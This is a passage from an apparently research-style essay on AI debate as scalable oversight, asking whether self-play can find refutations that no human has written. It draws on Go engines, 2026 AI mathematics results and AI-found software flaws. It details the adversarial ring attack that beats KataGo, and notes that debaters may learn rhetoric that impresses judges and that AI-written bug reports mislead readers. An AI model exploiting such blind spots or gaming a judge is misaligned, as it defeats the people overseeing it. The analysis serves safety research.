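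More recent studies point the same way. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was whichever one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models got 51 items wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the panel worth

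9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people happened not to share, but the models still departed from the majority together.

Choosing models from different families only partly prevents shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with classifiers that read a true-or-false judgment from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models' errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

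But different models know different things. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 17 models tested failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, but each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models tested on them. On the Colombian questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). Debate could in principle make better use of such differences than voting does, because a lone debater with the right objection can win by convincing the judge, even if most models disagree.

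Most of these tests probably understate the difficulty for debate, because a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, whereas a debater has to come up with the refutation. Low correlation between two models on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee that the second gives a particular unwritten refutation a higher probability. If it does, the gain could be very large. A model that gave the refutation a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million would produce it about 64 times in 64,000 tries. Published debate experiments have tended not to look for this gain. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal always took the critic and the judge from the same family, and they note that the two may fail in highly correlated ways. They planned a test across families.

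### What imitation alone can exceed

A model that learns from people can outperform the best of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them*. They trained small language models to predict the next move in records of human games, with no reward for winning, and capped the rating of the players in each model's data. The models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but the model with a cap of 1500 did no better than the players in its data.

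The improvement appeared when the researchers lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Near zero, the model almost always plays the move it considers most likely, which amounts to a majority vote among the players it learned from. Suppose each player finds the right move in some position 40% of the time. If their mistakes are spread evenly over six bad moves, each bad move has a 10% share, so the right move is the most common and the model almost always plays it. If they all make the same mistake, that bad move has a 60% share and the model almost always plays it instead.

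Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because its data were less varied, and they found that stronger players' moves varied less. They also say that their result is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond human experts. It shows only that a model can remove errors that people don't share.

An objection that nobody has made has no examples in the training text, and lowering the sampling temperature makes a debater even less likely to try it. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between two tokens' probabilities, so a token that was a thousand times less likely than the most likely token becomes a million times less likely. A low temperature helps a debater avoid careless mistakes, but a debater that needs to find unusual refutations has to sample more widely and accept more bad arguments.

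In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues trained models on text by simulated experts about a fictional world. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their text answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The researchers acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions, which a majority vote would preserve. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because experts then supply most of the text on each subject, but this helps little in a field without experts.

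Abreu and colleagues also describe how a model can answer questions that none of its sources could, by combining facts that different people know. They tested this with questions that required two facts when no single expert knew both. A debater trained to imitate human text could produce some unwritten refutations in the same way, if the facts are in print and the way of combining them is familiar. It could not get a missing measurement this way, or an idea like Cantor's before anyone had thought of it.

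### When models write the training text

Newer models also learn from text that earlier models wrote. Suppose models wrote half of a corpus and never made a certain rare objection that people make. The objection is then half as common as in human text alone. If its probability falls in proportion, a debater needs about twice as many tries to produce it. If models wrote nine tenths of the corpus, the debater needs about ten times as many. That increase is fairly small for an objection that already had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, provided that developers keep the human text. If each new corpus consisted only of the previous model's output, rare objections could disappear altogether.

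Model-written text may have a more serious effect on errors. The chess result depended on many players making different mistakes. Text from one widely used model is like millions of pages by a single author, so its misconceptions count millions of times in the majority vote. If several developers train on that text, their models will also share blind spots, and pairing them in a debate will help less. Jiang and colleagues suggest contamination from model-written text as one possible reason why models from different companies give such similar answers, but they could not test this because the companies keep their training details private.

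Training on model-written text can also teach a debater arguments that no person ever made. The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, for example, is now in print, and a debater trained on recent text can learn it as it would any human argument. Publication doesn't always make a refutation widely known, as Hall's forgotten counterexample showed, but it can let a model learn by reading what once took a long search to find. How far this widens the prior depends on how many such refutations machines find.

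## Have machines found refutations that no human had written?

Yes, machines have found them in board games since 2016 and on a large scale in mathematics in 2026. In nearly every case, something other than opinion decided whether the machine was right, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker or a program crash. A reward determined this way is a grounded reward. The systems differ in how much they learned from people. Go gives the cleanest comparison, because DeepMind built one program that started from human games and another that never saw any.

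### Go with and without human examples

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Go players call a reply that makes the opponent's plan fail a "refutation", and it is the counterpart of a refutation in debate.

AlphaGo learned from people first. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues describe training a network on 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted the next move correctly 57% of the time. They then used self-play to train a second network, which estimates who will win from any position. During a match, AlphaGo combined the two in a search that simulates many continuations. Each simulation starts with whichever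 move a has the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that started with a, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(a) is the first network's probability that a human would play a, N is the number of simulations so far, n(a) is how many of them started with a, and c is a constant.

The second term is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried. Suppose c is 5 and the search has run 10,000 simulations. A move with a human probability of 30% that has received half of the simulations gets a bonus of 0.03, while an untried move with a human probability of 0.01% gets 0.05. So a low prior delays a move but can't exclude it, and the second network estimates the move's worth as soon as the search tries it. A debater that samples arguments has to finish an argument and wait for the verdict to learn what it was worth.

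In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Experts advised against such a move so early because it gives the opponent too much territory underneath, and professional commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (Metz, 2016) reports that AlphaGo had estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play move 37. Lee won the fourth game with move 78, which AlphaGo had rated just as improbable, so a machine that searches can also miss an unlikely refutation.

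AlphaGo's developers used self-play to strengthen a copy of the network they had trained on human games. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, but the original guided the search better. The developers suggest that this is because people consider a varied range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Human examples were an advantage in a search that had to find unexpected moves.

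AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of Go and random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) that it played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught one became the stronger player within a day.

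Professionals had developed standard corner sequences, called joseki, that give both sides a fair result. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of these and later dropped some in favour of previously unknown variations. It also invaded corners early at the point on the third line from each edge, which teachers had long discouraged because it gives the opponent a strong wall facing the centre. AlphaGo Master, a version that had started from human games, played the same invasion, so learning from human examples had not tied it to expert opinion when it also had search and a reward determined by the rules. Learning without human games also had a drawback, since AlphaGo Zero was slow to understand ladders, the long diagonal chases that beginners learn in their first lessons.

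AlphaGo Zero's developers kept self-play varied by mixing random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. With 300 legal moves, the noise alone gives each one an average probability of about 1 in 1,200, whatever the network has learned. This works because a program can list every legal move in Go, but nobody can list every possible argument, and random noise in a language model's choice of tokens mostly produces nonsense.

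### The ring that self-play overlooked

KataGo is an open-source Go program that uses methods similar to AlphaGo Zero's. It has played tens of millions of games against itself and is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) left KataGo unchanged and trained an attacker solely to defeat it. The attacker won more than 97% of games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained against weak versions of KataGo before facing the strongest.

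The attacker's main strategy is to get KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surround that ring. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and losing so many stones at once decides the game. More search helped KataGo only partly. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is already enough for superhuman play, and still won 72% when KataGo ran ten million.

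The attacker is otherwise a poor player that amateurs can beat, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against a superhuman program without a computer's help. Neither human play nor KataGo's self-play had exposed this refutation, though it was easy to carry out and to confirm by counting the board.

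Self-play probably missed it because both copies misjudged the ring. A copy that misses the danger to its own ring also misses the opportunity in its opponent's, so the decisive positions rarely arise and the network gets little correction, since even a perfect reward can score only the games played. In the earlier debate notation, KataGo's mistake survived every reply in R, the set of replies that its own copy would try. The attacker's reward came from the same rules as KataGo's, but the attacker trained against a fixed opponent, which rewarded finding that opponent's particular weaknesses.

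In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. Some stopped the attacks that people already knew about, but each one failed against a newly trained attacker:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---:|
| Training KataGo on hand-made positions that contain such rings | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training attackers and defenders against each other | 81% |
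| Replacing the network with one of a different design, a vision transformer | 78% |

Most of the successful new attacks were further variants of the ring. The last result suggests that the blind spot is not specific to one type of network. Of the three, the repeated rounds are closest to what debate developers might try, and they still left a weakness that a new opponent could find. Go is also a favourable setting, with a small board, fixed rules and a reward that can't be gamed. A debate has far more possible moves, so its developers have less reason to expect self-play to cover them.

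### From human proofs to generated ones

Mathematics has a reward almost as clear as the result of a Go game. A proof written in Lean either passes the checker or fails, although someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from this reward. Silver and Sutton (2025) write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more.

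*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof was trained. The researchers started with a language model already trained on mathematics and computer code, and trained it further on human proofs from Lean's library. Another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and was then trained on its successes. Because disproofs counted as successes, a mistranslation that made a statement false could still give AlphaProof practice in refutation.

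At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. It took up to three days of computation per problem. The result shows that a system can start by imitating people and then learn mainly from its own attempts when a checker scores them. It isn't evidence of a refutation beyond human knowledge, because the setters already knew the answers.

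### The Jacobian counterexample

On July 19, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He had found it with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller raised as a question in 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around a point. Wherever the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so one can undo it locally. According to the conjecture, if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, a second polynomial map undoes the first everywhere.

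Alpöge's map takes a point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. At the second point, for example, the last coordinate of the output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the other coordinates takes a little more arithmetic, and checking the determinant takes long but routine calculus.

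Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Fortune that someone had already checked the result in the proof checker Lean by the time he woke the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with a different proof checker, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

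Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao calculates that 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero for it to be constant. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so three of them give only 360 to adjust. Brute force was therefore very unlikely to succeed, although a brute-force search had refuted Euler's conjecture.

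Tao also explains why the map works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Three different pairs give the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because any of the three brackets could be the linear factor. But if you start from a known pair and change the cubic slightly, each root moves only a little, so you can still tell which one belongs to the linear factor, as long as that root never meets either of the others. This kind of multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

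It remains to make this a map of ordinary three-dimensional space. The linear and quadratic polynomials have five coefficients between them. One equation keeps the linear factor's root away from the quadratic's two roots, and another restricts the cubics to a three-dimensional slice. Together, these equations leave a curved three-dimensional shape. For one kind of slice, polynomial formulas turn that shape into ordinary space, which gives the counterexample. Tao calls this step a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

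These ingredients are old. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) calls the mechanism "strikingly classical" and describes it through the tangent lines of a curve in the plane. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it, so a map that sweeps along the tangents reaches that point twice. Mathematicians also had reason to doubt the conjecture, because Sergey Pinchuk had already published a polynomial map of the real plane that sends different points to the same place, even though its determinant is never zero (but not constant).

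Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to see how someone could have found the map without AI. His paper *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) starts from the fact that no coordinate of an invertible polynomial map can be a product of simpler polynomials. Any map with a constant non-zero Jacobian determinant and a coordinate that factors is therefore a counterexample. The last coordinate of Alpöge's map factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z).

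The simplest polynomial worth trying as such a coordinate is x + x²y, which equals x(1 + xy). A known theorem rules it out in two variables. Van den Essen added a third variable to get x + x²y + x³z, and assumed that the other two coordinates contained z only to the first power. Van den Essen then set the unwanted terms of the determinant to zero and took the simplest option at each stage, which led to the equation 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0 for one remaining unknown. Its solution, λ = −2/3, gives Alpöge's map up to a change of coordinates.

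The derivation takes a few pages of algebra that specialists could have done decades earlier. But van den Essen already had the answer, and he writes that he had at first assumed that extending x + x²y in this way was "too much to hope for". Experts can leave a step untried because it looks hopeless, even when they are well able to do it. Other experts had worked on proofs, and Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* mentions flawed ones by Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner.

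The counterexample is a new combination of known ideas, one of the degrees of absence described earlier. It is also one of the most certain examples of a refutation no human had written, because the conjecture was famous, the counterexample fits in three lines, and the specialists who studied it would have recognised an earlier one.

Once the counterexample was public, others became easier to find. Within a day there was an infinite family of them, and Gao has since constructed new kinds in higher dimensions. The two-variable case is still open. According to *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), the author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether the related Gaussian Moments Conjecture might also have a small counterexample. The model produced one in four variables with no further help, and Claude Fable 5 found one in three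 variables after being shown that example. Earlier work had shown that the Gaussian Moments Conjecture would imply the Jacobian conjecture, so it had to be false, but nobody had an explicit counterexample. A hint that a claim is false can therefore help a debater find a refutation it would otherwise be unlikely to find, but nobody can give that hint in an actual debate over an open question.

### The other results of 2026

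The Jacobian counterexample was one of many. In May, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called this the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. The Algorithmic Bridge's account of July's results lists disproofs of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture.

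Aaronson notes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that two of the ten results OpenAI released in August concern groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. One disproves Connes' rigidity conjecture, which is about how far certain algebras determine the groups they come from. The other constructs a non-sofic group, which finite sets of permutations cannot approximate. Until then, nobody knew whether such a group existed.

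In October, OpenAI released manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results. By the time of the review, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. They very roughly estimate that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

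Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples. Most of the others are general proofs, so the model did not succeed mainly by searching for exceptions to general rules. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by early December, AIs or people with heavy AI assistance had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One of them was the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Alpöge settled in November with internal Claude models.

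A proof also refutes the opposite claim. In 2007, Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any quantum operation if it could consult the right classical source of answers. One of OpenAI's manuscripts proves that it can. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that most researchers in the area expected the opposite. A debater that had learned only to repeat expert opinion would probably have argued for the wrong side.

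The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to go furthest beyond what people had written. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture, told Aaronson that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information, where she had expected a more natural one. If she is right, the model did more than combine published ideas.

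She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help. According to Aaronson, humans appeared to have understood almost none of the new proofs by the day after the release. Lean could still certify the Unique Games proof. A human judge who had to rely on reading it would have had no good reason to reward it, and might have preferred a clearer argument that was wrong.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, all of these models had first learned from human text. Pretraining therefore does not confine a model to what people have written, at least when it can work on a problem at length. The results are much weaker evidence about how often a model finds the refutation it needs. OpenAI's model made publishable progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. Nobody knows how many of the remaining problems rest on false conjectures with a short refutation that the model missed.

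### Flaws in software and in published papers

A software flaw refutes the claim that a program is safe. Developers often look for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many random inputs and watching for crashes. They first write a fuzz target, a small piece of code that determines which part of the program receives the inputs. *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes how Google's open-source security team used language models to write new targets. One of them exposed a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that secures much of the internet's traffic. The team believes that the flaw had been there for about two decades and that existing human-written targets could not have revealed it.

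The model had learned from human code, and the check was to run a program and see it misbehave. That check had been available for years, but, as with KataGo's ring, no one had tried it in the right place. Programmers have long known about faults of this type, so the objection was new only in its application to this program.

By 2026, models had become a major source of such findings for some software. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines public records of software flaws. For OpenSSL and cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, most of the additional flaws disclosed in 2026 are credited to AI. For Firefox, Microsoft and the combined databases, AI credits account for only a small share of the increase. Growth is generally slower among more severe flaws, and the number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has risen much less than the number discovered.

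Careless use of models also produces many false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who leads cURL, ended the project's payments for reported flaws in January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, he writes that the share of genuine reports had fallen from over 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, and he blames AI-written reports for much of this. Such reports can sound convincing until someone tries to reproduce the problem, so a judge who only read them would reward many of the false ones.

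Errors in published papers are usually harder to confirm than crashes, because a person has to decide whether an objection is right. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, calculations and tables, in papers from leading AI conferences and journals. Experts reviewed 316 of the checker's objections and confirmed 263, so 17% were false alarms. Referees had missed these errors, so many of the refutations were probably ones no human had written, though they used familiar methods of checking.

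*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, using 83 papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its objections matched a known one. The test counted only errors that people had already identified, so some of the other objections may have been correct, and the true false-alarm rate could be well below 94%. Both studies used models that are now old, and current ones probably do better. The gap between the two results still shows how much a false-alarm rate depends on the type of error and on who decides what counts as an error.

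### Cheap checks and undisclosed training

In each of these successes, checking a result is much easier than finding it. People can count a Go board in minutes or test a reported crash by trying to reproduce it, and Lean can check a proof that no person has understood. Such checks let a machine make thousands of bad attempts without anyone mistaking them for good ones. This may explain why the most striking results come from fields that have such checks, and it makes those results a poor guide to fields where only a reader's judgment is available. A check used as a reward during training also shapes what a model tries, whereas one used afterwards only picks out the attempts that succeeded.

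For Go and AlphaProof, the developers published how the check entered training, but much less is public about the language models behind the 2026 results. Van den Essen writes that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the Jacobian counterexample, beyond the use of AI. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* quotes a mathematician's warning that the counterexample did not come from a one-line prompt, and Alpöge did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI released prompts and condensed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its 372 results. Willison (2026) pointed out that when OpenAI announced the ten results in August, it gave the cost of finding them but not the number of problems it had tried without success.

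In an account of a result on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic says that a staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The model found a new lower bound over two sessions, using 31 million output tokens. The account describes how people used the model after training, but not how it learned to do such work.

The companies have not published enough about training to show how the models became able to find new arguments. The models may have learned from feedback given by proof checkers and running programs, or by other models that graded written proofs. They may also have gained most of the ability in pretraining and needed only a long search to use it. If the ability came mostly from proof checkers, a debater rewarded only by a judge's verdict would lack what made these discoveries possible. If much of it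 came from graders reading ordinary prose, the results would be more encouraging for debate.

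## Can self-play reach new refutations without a grounded reward?

A verdict reward depends only on what the judge concludes from reading the debate. In theory, it can lead a debater to new refutations if the judge can check them from the text, but not if they rest on facts that no text contains. Even a judge who nearly always recognises the true refutation can train a debater to make bad objections instead.

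### The ceiling on human prejudgement

Developers often reward a language model according to an expert's judgement of its action, made before anyone has seen the consequences. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and argue against relying on it. They write that it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the model can't discover strategies that the rater undervalues. For example, some commentators at first suspected that AlphaGo's move 37 was a mistake. If they had set the reward, training would have made such moves rarer.

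Silver and Sutton would rather use signals from the environment, such as exam results, carbon dioxide levels or the measured strength of a material. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty is measuring an effect of the recipe. A debate judge is usually more like an expert who only reads the recipe and predicts how the cake will taste.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also argues from history that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events through spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each view by testing ideas against the world, and a model that can't do this becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

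This argument suits physics better than mathematics. Cantor showed that a list of decimals must be incomplete without running an experiment. AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's main examples, got its reward from a proof checker, which runs a computation without using any outside observations. Their essay therefore leaves open whether a careful reader could replace the checker.

### How recursion could ground a verdict

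Irving and colleagues had in effect answered this objection in 2018. In their scheme, the judge only has to settle the last claim the debate reaches, not appreciate the answer itself. They explain this with Go. A novice who can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for a countermove, ask the first copy for a reply, and continue until the game ends and the score decides the winner. The novice will then reward a good move, even one they would have dismissed on sight.

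The same procedure might work for arguments that the judge doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow the dispute to one inference. Both accept that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never met these terms can still see that she is wrong. Alice also can't switch to another step, because she has already said where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, since a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw.

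Later papers formalise the idea. In their work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle that a long computation can query for answers, and look for protocols that need only a few queries. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) analyses how little of a debate the judge has to read, and concludes that even complex tasks need "only minimal human judgments". In the protocol studied in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), one debater makes a claim about each successive step of a computation. The other can stop the debate at any step, and the judge then uses the oracle to settle that claim. All of these results depend on the oracle giving good answers.

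Recursion saves the judge time without improving the judge's standards. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved theorems covering computations that a person could have verified by reading the whole transcript. They point out that a very powerful system might do computations for which no transcript that a person could verify is of manageable length. So debate can get a judge to reward an answer that first seemed absurd, if it breaks down into steps the judge would accept.

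It also matters whether errors at the leaves are random or systematic. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving notes that a protocol can overcome random mistakes by asking often enough. If each of 101 people is independently right about a leaf claim 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if 60% of people share the same false belief, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Irving adds in a comment that such a bias can spoil the result even if the judge could examine every branch of the argument, so better debaters would not remove it.

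Silver and Sutton's objection is therefore much weaker when the leaf claims are sums, single inferences or facts that the judge can look up, because the verdict then depends on something close to a computation. The objection still applies when a leaf claim is itself a prediction. For example, a debate about whether a new alloy will be strong might end with the claim that its crystal structure looks stable. If the judge has to guess whether that is true, the judge is again prejudging the outcome.

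Correct verdicts would still not guarantee that the debaters learn. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* objects that the original complexity results assume an AI able to solve problems that, in the worst case, even a superhuman system probably couldn't. It argues that research on supervising superhuman systems should focus on learning instead.

### When the premises settle the answer

Some refutations follow from what a debater has already read. For example, Lander and Parkin's equation follows from the rules of arithmetic. Even here, information theory seems to show that self-play can't produce anything new. Let W be some fact about the world, X the human text that a model learned from, and Y anything that the model then computes from X. The data processing inequality states that

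I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Two copies of a model arguing with each other are only processing X, so their debates can't reveal more about W than X did.

The inequality is correct, but by its standard, anyone who knows arithmetic already has the information in Lander and Parkin's equation. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the usual measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see every consequence of the rules at once. For that observer, a trained AlphaZero contains almost nothing beyond a short description of the game and the training method, but for an observer with limited computing power, it contains megabytes of knowledge about how to play.

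They propose a measure for observers with limited computing power. Consider all the programs P that can predict some data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to correct its predictions. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer with that time limit can learn. The remaining bits look random to that observer.

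Computation can increase both quantities. A good pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret 128-bit key into a million bits. By the usual measure, the output contains at most 128 bits of information, but nearly all of the million bits look random to an observer with limited time. This added randomness doesn't help a debater, who needs structure.

Finzi and colleagues tested for structure with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell based on its own state and its two neighbours' states. They applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the result. With rule 15 the models soon learned everything there was to learn, and with rule 30 they made no progress. With rule 54 they kept improving as they got more compute, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally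 short and take the same amount of compute to run, so computation can create something worth learning but doesn't always.

Learning to predict human text can also require reasoning that its writers never did. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective novel, a model has to work it out from the clues, but the author may have chosen the murderer first. In a related experiment, models had to predict a cellular automaton's output with part of the starting row hidden. They learned to infer the hidden cells, but the compute required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

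The information-theoretic objection therefore doesn't rule out new refutations from self-play. But epiplexity measures only how much structure there is to learn, and Finzi and colleagues caution that it doesn't show whether that structure is useful for a particular task. A debater could learn a lot about what impresses a judge, so whether self-play produces refutations or rhetoric depends on what the judge rewards.

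### When the answer lies outside the text

No amount of computation can reveal how an unseen coin landed, and *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. In the paper, teams of language models write notes into a shared memory and use them in later work, and a "gate" selects which notes to keep. A self-contained gate can use any rule, including a random one, but its only input is the text. A grounded gate also gets a signal from outside, such as the result of running a program.

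The proof compares two worlds in which the models write the same notes with the same probabilities. Notes of type A are helpful in one world and harmful in the other, and notes of type B are the reverse. The system's error e lies between 0 and 1. Keeping a helpful note lowers it to (1 − κ)e, and keeping a harmful one raises it to κ + (1 − κ)e, where κ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much one note matters.

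Now run both worlds with the same random draws. The notes are identical, so a self-contained gate keeps the same ones in both. Each note of type A or B that it keeps helps in one world and does harm in the other. If S is the sum of the two errors, it becomes

(1 − κ)S + κ,

which is closer to 1 than before. If both worlds start with the same error, and that error is no more than one half, S starts at 1 or below and so can never fall. In at least one of the worlds, the expected error therefore ends up no lower than it began.

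Suppose the error starts at 0.2 in both worlds and κ is 0.5. Keeping one note of type A lowers the error to 0.1 in one world and raises it to 0.6 in the other. A grounded gate would keep only the helpful notes, so if a quarter of the proposed notes are helpful, the expected error falls to about 0.014 after 20 proposals in either world. A more capable reader does no better than a simple one here, because nothing in the text distinguishes the two worlds.

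The earlier debate about computer code depended on which version of a library the live system runs. If the debaters would write the same words whichever version was running, a judge who reads only those words can't be reliable in both cases. The judge has to look at the system or see a trustworthy record from it.

However, the theorem only concerns the worse of two worlds, and a judge with sound background knowledge may happen to be right about the actual one. It also assumes that the text is equally likely in both worlds. But human writing contains a lot of evidence about the world, and a debater that has run a test will write different things depending on the result. The theorem therefore applies most directly to refutations that need a measurement nobody has made.

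Chen and colleagues also make an exception for transcripts that contain everything a reader needs to confirm they are correct, such as a fully checkable proof. Lander and Parkin's equation is another example, because anyone can check it by doing the arithmetic. In such cases a verdict can be as reliable as a grounded reward.

### Discussion without a check

Another theorem concerns models that discuss a question and revise their answers with no judge. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) represents each model's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers. The probability that a model gives an answer equals that answer's share of the total weight. The model then sees the other models' answers and adds one unit of weight to an answer for each model that gave it.

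This works like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an urn holds six red balls and four blue ones, and red stands for the correct answer. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The expected share of red afterwards is

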